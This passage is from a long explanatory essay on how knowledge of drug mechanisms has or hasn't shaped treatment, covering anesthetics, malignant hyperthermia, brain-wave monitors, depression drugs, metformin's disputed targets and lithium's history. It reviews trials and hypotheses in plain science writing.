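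Meanwhile, doctors found a use for the side effect in patients whose tumors make the body produce dangerous amounts of cortisol. They lower the level with doses of etomidate too small to anesthetize. *Individualized medical treatment options in Cushing disease* describes etomidate as the only drug of its type that doctors can give intravenously. Knowing which enzyme etomidate blocks makes the treatment easier to understand, but a doctor who knew only that the drug lowers cortisol could have thought of it.

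### Malignant hyperthermia

In 1960 Michael Denborough and Roger Lovell, doctors in Melbourne, described a young man with a broken leg who was more worried about the anesthetic than the leg, because ten of his relatives had died after ether. He received halothane instead, but his temperature rose and he nearly died.

He had malignant hyperthermia, an inherited condition in which inhaled anesthetics or the muscle relaxant succinylcholine set off a runaway reaction in the muscles, which stiffen, use up their energy supply and overheat the body. In the 1960s most patients who had a full-blown attack died.

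Pigs get the same disease, and in 1975 Gaisford Harrison in Cape Town used them to show that dantrolene stops it. Dantrolene was already used to treat muscle spasms, and physiologists had evidence that it reduces the calcium release that makes muscle contract, so Harrison had a rough mechanism to reason from. The FDA approved the injectable form in 1979. The share of attacks that were fatal fell below 10 percent, partly because monitors detected the rise in carbon dioxide and temperature sooner.

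More than a decade later, in 1990 and 1991, researchers traced most cases of malignant hyperthermia to *RYR1*, the gene for the channel that releases calcium in muscle. In susceptible people the anesthetic makes this channel leak. The discovery confirmed why dantrolene works but did not lead to a better drug.

It did improve testing. Since the 1970s, specialist laboratories had been able to identify susceptible people by exposing muscle cut from the thigh to halothane and caffeine. Once doctors know a family's mutation, relatives can have a blood test instead. A positive result is usually enough reason for an anesthetist to avoid the triggers, but a negative result doesn't always rule out susceptibility. Some families have mutations that nobody has identified, so people at high risk may still need the biopsy.

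Pig breeders used to screen for a genetic fault by making piglets breathe halothane and removing the ones that went stiff. This missed healthy carriers, which had only one copy of the faulty gene. A DNA test finds the carriers too, and breeders used it to clear the mutation out of many herds.

### Brain-wave monitors

In perhaps one or two operations per thousand, a patient wakes during surgery and remembers it afterwards. This is more common when the patient is very ill or has had a muscle relaxant. Since the 1990s anesthetists have been able to use electrodes on the forehead to measure the bispectral index, which runs from 100 for fully awake to 0 for no brain activity. They usually aim for 40 to 60. The company that developed the index recorded brain waves from people on various anesthetics and fitted a formula to how sedated they were, so the discovery of the receptors contributed almost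 nothing to it.

The trials on awareness look contradictory until one checks what each compared the monitor with:

| Trial | Patients | Compared with | Awareness with monitor | Awareness without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware (2004) | 2,463 | Routine care | 2 | 11 |
| B-Unaware (2008) | 2,000 | Alarm on exhaled anesthetic | 2 | 2 |
| BAG-RECALL (2011) | about 6,000 | Alarm on exhaled anesthetic | 7 | 2 |

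The monitor prevented awareness better than routine care did, but no better than an alarm that sounded when the anesthetic in the patient's breath fell below about 0.7 MAC. The alarm is simpler and relies on MAC, Eger's measure from the 1960s. It doesn't work for patients who get only injected drugs, because they exhale too little of the drugs to measure. The case for using the monitor is stronger for these patients. In a Chinese trial of about 5,200 of them, published in 2011, 4 had awareness with the monitor and 15 without it.

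Doctors also hoped the monitors would prevent delirium, a confused state common in older people after surgery, by helping them avoid unnecessarily deep anesthesia. In an early trial of 921 patients in Hong Kong, 15.6 percent of monitored patients developed delirium, compared with 24.1 percent of the others. In the ENGAGES trial of 1,232 patients in St. Louis, the rates were 26 percent with guidance from brain waves and 23 percent without. In a Canadian trial of 1,140 patients having heart surgery, the rate was 18 percent in both groups.

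Perhaps these later trials didn't change the depth of anesthesia enough. In ENGAGES, the monitored group got only slightly less anesthetic than the other group. Another study deliberately held 515 patients at an index of either 50 (lighter anesthesia) or 35 (deeper). Delirium affected 19 percent of the first group and 28 percent of the second. So very deep anesthesia may be harmful, but using a monitor has not reliably prevented delirium.

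Knowing the targets helps anesthetists deal with one weakness of the device. Ketamine can raise the index while the patient becomes more deeply anesthetized, and nitrous oxide barely changes it. Anesthetists noticed this by using the drugs, and the targets help explain it. The designers had fitted the formula mainly to drugs that strengthen GABA's effects, while ketamine and nitrous oxide block NMDA receptors. An anesthetist who knows this can be wary of the index when using any new drug that blocks those receptors.

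### Two anesthetics for depression

The clearest benefit of knowing about the GABA-A receptor came in psychiatry. In 1941 Hans Selye found that large doses of progesterone, a pregnancy hormone, put rats to sleep, and in the 1970s doctors used a synthetic relative, alfaxalone, as an anesthetic. In the 1980s researchers discovered that alfaxalone and allopregnanolone, which the body makes from progesterone, both strengthen the GABA-A receptor. Allopregnanolone rises during pregnancy and drops steeply after birth, and some women may become depressed after childbirth because their receptors don't adjust to the drop. In 2008 Jamie Maguire and Istvan Mody reported that mice with too few of one GABA-A subunit neglected their pups and behaved as if depressed, and that a drug acting on the receptor improved their behavior.

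The company Sage Therapeutics turned allopregnanolone itself into a drug, brexanolone, which women received intravenously over 60 hours. In two late-stage trials with 246 women, scores on a standard 52-point depression scale fell by 14.6 to 19.5 points on the drug, depending on the trial and dose, and by 12.1 to 14.0 on placebo. The FDA approved it in March 2019 as the first drug specifically for postpartum depression. A few women lost consciousness during the infusion, as one might expect with a drug related to an anesthetic, so patients had to stay under observation. The drug alone cost about $34,000. Sage stopped selling it at the end of 2024.

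Its successor, zuranolone, is a capsule that women take for two weeks. In a trial of 196 women, depression scores fell by 15.6 points on zuranolone and 11.6 on placebo after 15 days. A difference was visible by the third day, whereas the usual antidepressants take weeks to work. The FDA approved zuranolone for postpartum depression in August 2023 but turned it down for depression in general, for which the trial evidence had been weaker.

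The theory that led to these drugs may be partly wrong. Studies haven't consistently found lower allopregnanolone in women who become depressed, and benzodiazepines such as Valium also strengthen GABA-A receptors but aren't good antidepressants. Defenders answer that allopregnanolone acts on a wider set of GABA-A receptors, including ones outside the junctions between nerve cells. That's plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains the benefit in women. Even so, I doubt anyone would have given new mothers a 60-hour infusion of a breakdown product of progesterone if the receptor work hadn't been done.

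Knowledge of ketamine's target was only part of what led to its use for depression. It had been an approved anesthetic since 1970, and in 1973 two psychiatrists in Iran reported giving it to psychiatric patients, without any theory about receptors. In 1990 researchers found that drugs that block the NMDA receptor, as ketamine does, made mice behave as they do on antidepressants. A group at Yale then gave a low dose of ketamine to a handful of depressed patients and reported in 2000 that they improved within three days. In a second small trial, published in 2006, 71 percent of patients responded to ketamine within a day, and none responded to placebo. In March 2019 the FDA approved esketamine, one of ketamine's two mirror-image forms, as a nasal spray for depression that had resisted other treatments.

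Knowing ketamine's target, the NMDA receptor, helped bring the drug into psychiatry, but the target has since been a poor predictor of which drugs relieve depression. Memantine and lanicemine block the same receptor and did badly in depression trials. Some researchers now attribute ketamine's antidepressant effect to its breakdown products or to its action on opioid receptors.

Others suspect that much of ketamine's benefit comes from expectation, because patients can usually tell that they have had the drug. In 2023 a group at Stanford tested this by giving ketamine or a placebo to 40 depressed patients who were under general anesthesia for surgery. Both groups improved a lot, by about the same amount. The trial was small, and the other anesthetics might have interfered with ketamine's effect. But if the result holds up, it would count against any explanation of the benefit that starts with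 ketamine's action on a receptor.

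## What has the long dispute over metformin's mechanism produced?

More than 200 million people take metformin every day, according to Dettlaff-Pokora and Swierczynski (2026) in *The Molecular Mechanisms of Metformin's Action on Blood Lipid Profile*. They take it for type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to the hormone insulin and glucose builds up in the blood. Metformin lowers blood glucose without pushing it dangerously low, rarely causes weight gain and costs very little. But after more than sixty years, researchers still disagree about which organ it works in.

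### How metformin outlasted phenformin

Metformin's history begins with goat's rue, an old European herbal remedy rich in guanidine. In 1918 researchers found that guanidine lowers blood glucose in animals. Chemists in Dublin made metformin, a related compound, in 1922. But doctors first used insulin that same year and lost interest in the alternatives, according to NPS MedicineWise.

Interest in metformin returned after Eusebio Garcia, a doctor in the Philippines, treated flu patients with it in 1949 and blood glucose fell in some of them. The French physician Jean Sterne followed this up by comparing several related compounds in animals. He picked metformin because it worked and did little harm, and gave it to patients in Paris. In 1957 he reported that some adults with diabetes could stop taking insulin and others needed less.

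An American group published similar results for phenformin the same year. Phenformin and metformin are both biguanides, molecules built from two joined guanidines. Phenformin was stronger and sold far better, but some patients developed lactic acidosis, in which lactic acid builds up in the blood. About half of them died. Estimates of lactic acidosis with phenformin range from 40 to 64 cases per 100,000 patients a year. *Metformin*, a March 2026 review by Bailey, Gwilt and Brand, gives a rate of 3 to 10 for metformin. Phenformin left the US market in the late 1970s and much of Europe soon after.

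Metformin was nearly withdrawn too. The FDA approved it only at the end of 1994, after years of questions and new trials. In 1998 a large British trial, the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, made it the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes. Among overweight patients, 342 took metformin and 411 were treated mainly with diet, and deaths were 36 percent lower on metformin. The groups were small for such an important conclusion, though later studies of patient databases mostly supported it. Nobody had yet found a convincing target for the drug.

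### Complex I and AMPK

Mitochondria burn fuel by passing electrons along a chain of large proteins, and the cell uses the energy to make ATP, which powers most of its work. Complex I is the main point where electrons enter this chain. *The Mechanism of Action of Biguanides* reports that two groups independently found in 2000 that metformin inhibits complex I.

In *Evidence that metformin exerts its anti-diabetic effects through inhibition of complex 1*, Owen, Doran and Halestrap exposed liver tumor cells to 50 micromolar metformin. After 60 hours, the cells' mitochondria burned 30 percent less of a fuel whose electrons enter at complex I. Their use of succinate, whose electrons enter further along, did not change, so the fault had to be at complex I.

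This fitted what doctors had measured in patients. The liver uses a lot of ATP to make new glucose between meals, so a shortage of ATP would reduce how much it makes. In diabetes the liver makes too much glucose, and in one study metformin reduced its output by about 25 percent.

In 2001 Zhou and colleagues added AMPK, an enzyme that responds to low energy in cells, to the account of how metformin works. When ATP runs low, AMP accumulates and activates AMPK, which then shuts down processes that use a lot of energy, such as making glucose. *Molecular Mechanisms of Metformin for Diabetes and Cancer Treatment* describes the main experiment. The group screened more than 10,000 molecules for an AMPK inhibitor and found compound C. Liver cells treated with it responded less to metformin. Four years later another group deleted LKB1, the enzyme that activates AMPK, from the livers of mice, and metformin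 stopped lowering their blood glucose.

Neither experiment isolated AMPK, because compound C inhibits many other enzymes and LKB1 activates about a dozen besides AMPK. In 2010, Marc Foretz and colleagues removed AMPK itself from the livers of mice. Metformin still reduced glucose production, as *Role of Mitochondria in the Mechanism(s) of Action of Metformin* recounts. Foretz's group suggested that the shortage of ATP and the rise in AMP restrain glucose production directly, without AMPK. This left complex I as the leading candidate, although that explanation also had a serious problem.

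### The concentration problem

Metformin is a very weak inhibitor of complex I. In *Cellular and Molecular Mechanisms of Metformin Action*, LaMoia and Shulman (2020) put its concentration in patients' blood at 10 to 40 micromolar and estimate that the liver is exposed to 60 to 90 micromolar. Laboratories have consistently seen substantial inhibition only at 1,000 to 5,000 micromolar (1 to 5 millimolar). Many of the cell experiments they list used more than 1 millimolar, and one used up to 200 millimolar.

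A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. If a drug at concentration *C* binds one site on an enzyme, and IC50 is the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity, the share of activity blocked is

*C* / (*C* + IC50).

For metformin and complex I, a commonly cited IC50 is 19.4 millimolar. The tissue levels below come from Bailey and colleagues.

| Tissue | Metformin, millimolar | Complex I activity blocked |
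|---|---|---|
| Lining of the human small intestine | 3 to 4 | 13 to 17% |
| Liver (mainly from rodents) | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 1.5% |
| Blood | about 0.01 | 0.05% |

On these figures, metformin should do almost nothing to complex I in the liver. Defenders of the liver account reply that metformin is positively charged and the inside of a mitochondrion is negative, which would draw the drug in. At body temperature, every 61 millivolts across the membrane can concentrate such a molecule tenfold, so a typical 180 millivolts could concentrate it about 850-fold. Hannah Bridges and colleagues proposed in 2014 that metformin concentrates inside mitochondria this way. Fontaine (2014), in *Metformin and respiratory chain complex I*, objected that they had not tested the idea directly and that the few published results did not support it. Bailey and colleagues report that studies of isolated mitochondria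 found only about 50 micromolar metformin inside.

In 2023, Judy Hirst, Hannah Bridges and their co-workers located the sites where biguanides bind within complex I, according to the MRC Mitochondrial Biology Unit at Cambridge. This shows that the drugs can bind complex I, but not whether enough metformin reaches it in a patient's liver.

### Targets that need less of the drug

Several groups looked for a target that metformin affects at the concentrations found in patients. In 2014, Gerald Shulman's laboratory proposed that the drug inhibits an enzyme called mitochondrial glycerophosphate dehydrogenase. This would make it harder for the liver to make glucose from lactate and glycerol, but not from other raw materials such as alanine. Experiments at realistic doses show that pattern, and LaMoia and Shulman, defending their own laboratory's idea, argue that no rival account predicts it. Other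 researchers could not reproduce the inhibition, and Shulman's group later proposed that metformin instead acts on complex IV, at the end of the electron transport chain, and that this slows the dehydrogenase.

In 2022, a Chinese group renewed the case for AMPK, reporting that low levels of metformin bind PEN2, a protein on the lysosome (the cell's recycling compartment), and that this activates AMPK without any shortage of ATP. When they deleted PEN2 from the intestines of mice, metformin lowered blood glucose less. Deleting it from the liver changed only the drug's effect on liver fat.

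*Low-dose metformin requires brain Rap1 for its antidiabetic action* (2025) moved the search to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps regulate blood glucose. Makoto Fukuda's group at Baylor College of Medicine used mice that lacked a signaling protein, Rap1, in the forebrain. According to Ahmad and Akhtar's *Low-dose metformin in the brain* (2026), an injection of 150 milligrams per kilogram produced 4.6 micromolar metformin in the hypothalamus and lowered glucose in normal mice, but not in mice without forebrain Rap1. Those mice still responded to insulin and four other diabetes drugs, so their blood glucose could still be lowered. Forcing Rap1 to stay active also weakened metformin's effect.

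That is good evidence that Rap1 matters in these mice. But the group injected metformin into the abdomen, whereas patients swallow it, which exposes the gut lining to far more of the drug. At higher doses, metformin still partly worked without Rap1. Khan and Khan (2026) point out in *Beyond the Liver* that in people, metformin levels are much lower in the fluid around the brain than in the blood, and nobody knows whether enough reaches the relevant nerve cells.

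### A yeast enzyme in the gut

Ordinary doses of metformin reach millimolar levels only in the gut lining. In *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control*, Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tested whether inhibiting complex I there explains the drug's effects.

They began with blood samples that other researchers had taken from 33 people without diabetes before and after metformin. Of 155 known substances, citrulline fell most significantly. The small intestine supplies the blood's citrulline (the liver also makes some but uses it up there), and the gut's mitochondria need their own ATP to make it. A drop in citrulline therefore suggests that metformin slows mitochondria in the gut.

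To test this, the group bred mice in which only the cells lining the intestine made NDI1, a yeast enzyme that does part of complex I's job. NDI1 takes electrons from the same source and passes them to the next carrier in the chain, but metformin doesn't inhibit it, so a cell with NDI1 can keep its electron chain running when complex I is blocked. The group had earlier put NDI1 in every tissue of the mouse and found that metformin worked less well, which implicated complex I but not any particular organ.

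After an overnight fast, the mice received metformin or water by stomach tube, then glucose half an hour later. Metformin kept blood glucose lower in ordinary mice, but its effect was much smaller in mice with NDI1 in the gut. The result was similar at two doses and in obese mice. It also held when the researchers injected the glucose into the abdomen, so metformin can't have worked only by slowing the absorption of sugar from food. The gut lining must have been taking glucose out of the blood.

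Cells that can't burn fuel efficiently in their mitochondria rely more on glycolysis, which yields much less ATP per glucose molecule and produces lactate. In ordinary mice, metformin made the gut take up more of a radioactive form of glucose and raised lactate in the blood. It did neither in the NDI1 mice, and it no longer lowered their citrulline.

Another test casts doubt on older evidence that metformin acts in the liver. Researchers often give an animal pyruvate, which the liver can turn into glucose, and take a smaller rise in blood glucose as a sign that the liver is making less. Metformin reduced this rise in ordinary mice, but much less in mice with NDI1 in the gut. Some of the pyruvate had evidently been going to the intestine, so earlier studies may have attributed an effect in the gut to the liver.

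The yeast enzyme NDI1 did not completely block metformin's effect on glucose, and Sebo and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Metformin may have targets other than complex I, or NDI1 may be an imperfect substitute for complex I because it doesn't pump the protons that mitochondria use to make ATP. NDI1 tended to block more of the effect at the lower dose, which fits the second explanation, since a large dose could overwhelm an imperfect substitute. But NDI1 completely blocked the effect of berberine, a plant compound that also inhibits complex I and mostly stays in the gut. If NDI1 can fully compensate for berberine's inhibition of complex I, metformin seems somewhat more likely to have other targets.

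The study used only male mice and no formal randomization, and the researchers knew which animals had received which treatment. Most of the tests measured the effect of a single dose. When obese mice got metformin in their drinking water for a month, it did not lower their glucose, with or without NDI1. One of the concentrations was the same as in the PEN2 work, so the result raises a problem for the PEN2 account. Sebo and colleagues think the drug builds up in the gut lining only when it arrives in a surge, as it does when a patient swallows a tablet.

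The gut account also has to explain why the liver's glucose output falls in patients. Sebo and colleagues answer that it doesn't fall in people with mild or recent diabetes, who make up most users, and that metformin instead clears glucose from their blood faster. LaMoia and Shulman rely mainly on patients with poorly controlled diabetes, whose livers overproduce glucose the most. Both groups could be right about the patients they describe. Bailey and colleagues, one of whom works for the drugmaker Merck in Germany, take this view and argue that complex I matters in the gut while other targets matter in the liver and muscle. Their theory fits the evidence best, but it is also hard to refute because it allows a different target for each organ.

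### Drugs that activate AMPK directly

If metformin worked by activating AMPK, a drug that activated it more strongly might work better. Merck in the United States developed such a compound, MK-8722, which activates all twelve forms of AMPK found in mammals. In 2017 its researchers reported that it lowered blood glucose in diabetic mice and in monkeys, mostly by making muscle take up more glucose. It also enlarged the animals' hearts and added glycogen, the body's stored form of glucose, to them. The hearts seemed to work normally, but people with diabetes already have more heart disease and would take the drug for decades, so few companies would accept the risk.

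An earlier warning had come from studies of families with heart disease rather than from research on metformin. Geneticists had known since 2001 that some mutations in *PRKAG2*, the gene for one part of AMPK, cause thickened hearts loaded with glycogen and dangerous heart rhythms.

In a 12-week trial in 120 patients with fatty livers, another direct activator, PXL770, missed its main goal of significantly reducing liver fat compared with placebo. No direct AMPK activator has become a standard diabetes treatment. Research on metformin helped prompt the development of these drugs, but companies would probably have become interested in AMPK anyway because exercise also activates it in muscle.

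### Tablets aimed at the gut

A company called Elcelyx pursued the idea that metformin acts in the gut ten years before the NDI1 experiment. It coated metformin tablets to dissolve only in the lower small intestine, where the body absorbs less of the drug, so about half as much reached the blood as from ordinary tablets. If metformin worked mainly through the blood, the delayed-release version should have been much weaker.

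In a 12-week trial of 240 patients, published in 2016, delayed-release metformin tablets were about 40 percent more potent, milligram for milligram, than extended-release ones at lowering fasting glucose. This is some of the best human evidence that metformin works partly through the gut. But the practical gain was small. In a later 16-week trial of 571 patients, 1,500 milligrams of delayed-release metformin lowered long-term blood glucose less than 2,000 milligrams of ordinary metformin did. The delayed-release tablets might suit people with weak kidneys, who need to keep metformin out of their blood, but they have not replaced the ordinary ones.

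Elcelyx needed to know which organ mattered for metformin's effect, but not which molecule the drug acted on. Doctors had seen decades earlier that intravenous metformin does little to blood glucose in the short term, and others had measured very high levels of the drug in the gut wall. Neither finding depended on whether metformin works by inhibiting complex I.

### Lactate and misleading scans

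Inhibition of complex I convincingly explains how these drugs can cause lactic acidosis. Owen and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2000, and it fits well with the potencies that Sebo and colleagues cite. Phenformin inhibits complex I about 45 times as strongly as metformin, so it can act on organs that metformin barely affects. The gut produces most of the extra lactate from metformin, and the rest of the body normally turns it back into glucose. The explanation came more than twenty years after regulators withdrew phenformin because it caused lactic acidosis in patients.

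The account also explains a problem with cancer scans. Tumors take up a lot of glucose, so doctors inject a radioactive version and look for bright spots with a PET scanner. In patients on metformin, the intestines light up too and can hide a tumor. Radiologists noticed this in their own images, and by the early 2010s doctors routinely stopped the drug before such scans. Experiments with the NDI1 mice later showed why the intestines light up.

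Sebo and colleagues make one new suggestion for patients, that citrulline supplements might restore the benefits of exercise training that metformin seems to blunt. The body uses citrulline to make nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels during exercise. The supplements are cheap and easy to test, and probably no one would have thought of using them this way without this work, but the idea is still a hypothesis.

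### The cancer hypothesis

In 2005 a Scottish study found less cancer among people with diabetes who took metformin, and many similar studies followed. The mechanism made the finding look plausible. According to *Metformin—A Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus Drug—And Ovarian Cancer* (Sielski, Shuhd and colleagues, 2026), blocking complex I deprives a tumor cell of ATP, and AMPK then switches off mTOR, a protein that drives growth. Metformin also lowers insulin, which some tumors use as a growth signal. In 2014 researchers ran the yeast enzyme test on human colon cancer cells. Metformin slowed the growth of ordinary tumors in mice but not of tumors that made the yeast enzyme, NDI1.

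The largest test in breast cancer was MA.32, which enrolled 3,649 women without diabetes who had already been treated for the disease. They took 850 milligrams of metformin or a placebo twice a day for up to five years. In the main analysis, of 2,533 women with hormone-sensitive tumors, the hazard ratio for a recurrence, a new cancer or death was 1.01 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.21). The drug did not help the other women either. A subgroup of about 620 women with HER2-positive tumors, which carry extra copies of a growth receptor, seemed to benefit, but this finding was exploratory and needs its own trial.

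Newer results are similar. The STAMPEDE trial tested adding metformin to standard treatment in 1,874 men with advanced prostate cancer. The hazard ratio for death, reported in 2025, was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so a small benefit is possible. In about 400 men with early prostate cancer, metformin didn't delay progression. Two smaller trials combined it with chemotherapy and radiation for lung cancer. One found no benefit, and in the other, which had only 54 patients, those on metformin did worse.

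Even before the trials, there was good reason for doubt, because laboratory studies often exposed cancer cells to a hundred or more times the concentration of metformin found in patients' blood. Many early patient studies also made the drug look protective by counting people as users from the start of follow-up, although they had to survive long enough to receive it. The evidence for aspirin against cancer also began with observational studies, but some randomized trials have since supported it. Metformin's mechanism mostly made a biased result more credible, and helped draw thousands of patients into trials that found little benefit.

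### Where the dose and the kidney limits came from

Doctors start metformin at about 500 milligrams a day and raise the dose slowly because the drug often upsets the stomach. The usual full dose of about 2,000 milligrams a day comes from trials in the 1990s that compared doses and found little further benefit above that. Nobody derived it from a molecular target, and doing so now would be hard because researchers disagree about which tissue's metformin concentration matters.

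The kidney limits have a more mixed origin. Most cases of lactic acidosis on metformin occurred in people with failing kidneys, and pharmacokinetics explains why. The body doesn't break metformin down, and healthy kidneys clear it from more than 400 milliliters of blood per minute. The average level in the blood is the amount absorbed per minute divided by this clearance. Someone who takes 2,000 milligrams a day absorbs about 1,100, or 0.76 milligrams a minute, which gives a level of about 1.9 milligrams per liter. If clearance falls to a third, the level rises to 5.7. Bailey and colleagues associate lactic acidosis with levels considerably above 5.

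This explanation concerns how the body handles metformin, as with lithium and the kidneys, and does not involve complex I. It also helped keep metformin in use. Unlike metformin, phenformin could build up even in patients with healthy kidneys, because the liver breaks down much of a dose and about 9 percent of people of European descent carry gene variants that slow this process.

American labels warned about kidney disease from the start, five years before the complex I papers. The first limits were strict and kept metformin from many people with mildly reduced kidney function. Patient data later supported looser limits. A review of 347 trials and comparative studies found no cases of lactic acidosis in 70,490 patient-years on metformin. When there are no cases in *N* patient-years, the true rate is very probably below 3/*N*, which here is about 4 per 100,000 patient-years. These studies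 often left out the sickest patients, but surveys of people with moderate kidney disease were also fairly reassuring. In 2016, after doctors had petitioned for the change, the FDA relaxed its rules. Doctors now avoid metformin when the estimated filtration rate, a standard measure of kidney function, is below 30 (a healthy young adult has about 100), and generally don't start it between 30 and 45. From 45 to 60, HCPLive advises continuing treatment and checking the kidneys every three to six months.

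The gut account does bear on when to take the tablets. Sebo and colleagues argue that a dose just before or during a meal should best limit the rise in glucose afterwards. Patients have long taken metformin with food anyway, because doing so is easier on the stomach.

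## What has 75 years of research into lithium's mechanism produced?

Lithium is a metal that patients take as a salt, usually lithium carbonate. It is mainly used to treat bipolar disorder, in which periods of mania (racing thoughts, little sleep, reckless behavior and sometimes delusions) alternate with periods of depression. In the body the salt releases lithium ions, single charged atoms that are its only active ingredient. Because the drug is so simple, researchers expected for decades that they would soon explain how it works.

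### A false theory that led to a useful drug

Nineteenth-century doctors gave lithium for gout, in which uric acid forms crystals in the joints, because lithium carbonate dissolves uric acid in a test tube. Some also blamed uric acid for mental illness. *Lithium and Therapeutic Targeting of GSK-3* (Snitow, Bhansali and Klein, 2021) reports that the English physician Alfred Garrod recommended lithium in 1859 for "brain gout", which included mania. It also reports that the Danish psychiatrists Carl and Frederik Lange later gave lithium for recurring depression. Most doctors had abandoned the uric acid theory by the early 1900s.

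John Cade, a psychiatrist in Melbourne, revived a version of an older theory in the 1940s when he suspected that uric acid played a part in mania. To test this on guinea pigs, he needed a form of uric acid that dissolved in water, so he used its lithium salt. The animals became sluggish, and Cade concluded that lithium had calmed them. After taking some himself to check that it was safe, he gave it to about a dozen patients. In 1949 he reported that people who had spent years in institutions had improved remarkably, and that they became manic again when they stopped taking it.

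In *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, Belmaker (2025) calls the discovery a "comedy of errors". Uric acid does not cause mania. Rodents that swallow lithium for weeks do not become sedated. Cade had injected it into his guinea pigs' abdomens, where it causes painful ulcers, so they may have kept still from pain. The relapses were much better evidence than the guinea pigs' behaviour, because they occurred in patients after the drug was withdrawn.

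Cade's first patient died of lithium poisoning in 1950, and Cade forbade the drug's use in his hospital. By then lithium already had a bad name because of deaths from its use as a salt substitute. In 1948 American companies had begun selling lithium chloride, which tastes salty, in place of table salt, and cardiologists recommended it to people with heart failure, who had to avoid sodium. By 1949 some users had died. The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, and when the body is short of sodium they retain more of both. People on a low-sodium diet were therefore especially likely to poison themselves, and they were adding the substitute to their food with no fixed dose.

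### How doctors made lithium safe

The solution was the flame photometer, which burns a small sample of blood and measures the light that lithium gives off, so a laboratory can quickly work out how much is there. In Denmark, Mogens Schou studied lithium in dogs and found, by trial and error, the range of blood levels within which he could give it safely. Schou had already led a randomized trial of lithium in mania, published in 1954, and he and his colleagues went on to test whether it prevents new episodes.

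The Danish group's early evidence compared patients before and during treatment, which convinced few skeptics because bipolar disorder comes and goes on its own. The British psychiatrist Barry Blackwell attacked it fiercely. So the group took 84 patients who were doing well on lithium and secretly switched some of them to a placebo. Within five months, 21 of the 39 on placebo had relapsed, compared with none of the 45 on lithium. The group published this in 1970, the year the FDA approved lithium for mania, making the United States the fiftieth country to do so.

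Schou needed a way to measure lithium in the blood, but not an explanation of how it affects mood.

### The inositol hypothesis

Inositol is a small molecule, related to sugars, that cells use to pass signals from their surface to their interior. When a chemical messenger reaches certain receptors on a nerve cell, an enzyme splits PIP2, a fatty molecule in the membrane. One of the pieces, IP3, is inositol carrying three phosphate groups, and it makes the cell release stored calcium. Other enzymes then remove the phosphates one by one. Inositol monophosphatase removes the last, turning IP1 into free inositol, which the cell uses to rebuild PIP2 for the next signal.

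Lithium inhibits the enzyme inositol monophosphatase. *Lithium and fluoxetine regulate the rate of phosphoinositide synthesis in neurons* (Saiardi and Mudge, 2018) gives the inhibition constant, a measure of how much of a drug it takes to block an enzyme, as 0.8 millimolar. The blood of patients taking lithium contains 0.4 to 1 millimolar of it (the same number as in milliequivalents per liter). In 1989 Michael Berridge and two colleagues proposed that lithium works by depriving nerve cells of recycled inositol, so that they run short of PIP2 and respond less to signals.

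The idea was attractive because of an oddity in how lithium blocks the enzyme. It binds only when the enzyme is already holding IP1, so the block gets stronger as IP1 builds up. Let *s* be the amount of IP1 relative to the amount at which the uninhibited enzyme works at half its top speed. With lithium at 0.8 millimolar, the share of the enzyme's activity that is lost is

*s* / (1 + 2*s*).

Lithium blocks 8 percent of the activity in a quiet cell, where *s* is 0.1, and 48 percent in a very busy one, where *s* is 10. It could therefore act mainly on overactive cells even though it reaches every cell in the body.

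Measurements in brains have mostly not supported the hypothesis. Lithium lowers brain inositol by about a quarter, but only temporarily, and doesn't change the amount of PIP2. Earlier experiments did find that PIP2 and related lipids fell in nerve cells, but only after researchers had overstimulated the cells with a drug for a long time. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that whole-brain measurements could miss a shortage in the few cells that control mood.

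Saiardi and Mudge looked for a subtler effect by growing nerve cells from the cortex of rats and treating them with 1 millimolar lithium for 20 hours. IP1 rose about eightfold, which confirms that lithium was blocking the enzyme. Inositol and PIP2 stayed about the same, but the cells made new PIP2 and related lipids much more slowly. The antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) sped up this production, which is interesting because antidepressants can set off mania in people with bipolar disorder. But the experiment also counts against the original hypothesis, because fluoxetine cut the cells' inositol by nearly half without reducing their PIP2, so a shortage of inositol can't explain the slower lipid production in these cells.

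The evidence from mice is similarly mixed. *IP3 accumulation and/or inositol depletion* (Sade, Toker and colleagues, 2016) describes two strains, one without the gene for the enzyme and the other without the gene for a protein that carries inositol into cells. Both behave like mice on lithium in several tests. But the mice without the enzyme have normal inositol levels in the brain regions examined. The mice without the carrier have about 60 percent less brain inositol than normal, yet they don't show the expected fall in the membrane lipid from which cells make PIP2.

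Sade's group therefore considered the opposite possibility, that lithium works because molecules earlier in the chain accumulate. When they put IP3 into the brains of normal mice, the mice spent 30 percent less time floating motionless in a tank of water, a standard test for antidepressants. The mice were also 35 percent less active after a dose of amphetamine, the usual way to model mania in mice. If lithium works this way, it strengthens part of the signal that Berridge thought it weakened. Snitow and colleagues cite other genetic experiments in which mice had less inositol than mice on lithium but did not behave like them.

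If lithium acts by depriving cells of inositol, extra inositol should undo its effects. In rats, it reversed some of the changes in behavior that lithium causes, but Belmaker reports that it failed as an antidote to lithium poisoning. That failure shows that lithium doesn't kill by depleting inositol, but depletion could still be how it steadies mood.

### The GSK-3 hypothesis

The rival hypothesis came from research on embryos. Lithium makes frog embryos grow a second body axis, and it makes slime molds form too much stalk and too few spores. In the 1990s biologists noticed that disabling an enzyme called glycogen synthase kinase-3 (GSK-3) had the same effects. A kinase attaches phosphate groups to other proteins, and GSK-3, which is active most of the time, often switches those proteins off or marks them for destruction. Peter Klein, one of Snitow's coauthors, helped show in 1996 that lithium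 inhibits GSK-3 directly. It does so by taking the place of magnesium, which the enzyme needs.

Snitow and colleagues put lithium's inhibition constant for GSK-3 at 1 to 2 millimolar. By the formula used above for metformin and complex I, the lithium in a patient's blood would block 17 to 50 percent of the enzyme. The actual figure would be lower because magnesium competes for the same site. Belmaker uses a constant of 2.1 millimolar and objects that appreciable inhibition begins only at or above the top of the therapeutic range, so it might explain lithium's toxicity better than its benefits.

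Defenders of the GSK-3 explanation answer that a small direct effect on the enzyme may be enough. GSK-3 helps keep itself active by interfering with the enzymes that would inactivate it. If lithium weakens that interference, the cell's own signals can inactivate more GSK-3. There is some evidence for this, because lithium increases the chemical mark by which cells inactivate GSK-3, but nobody has shown that this happens in patients and steadies their mood.

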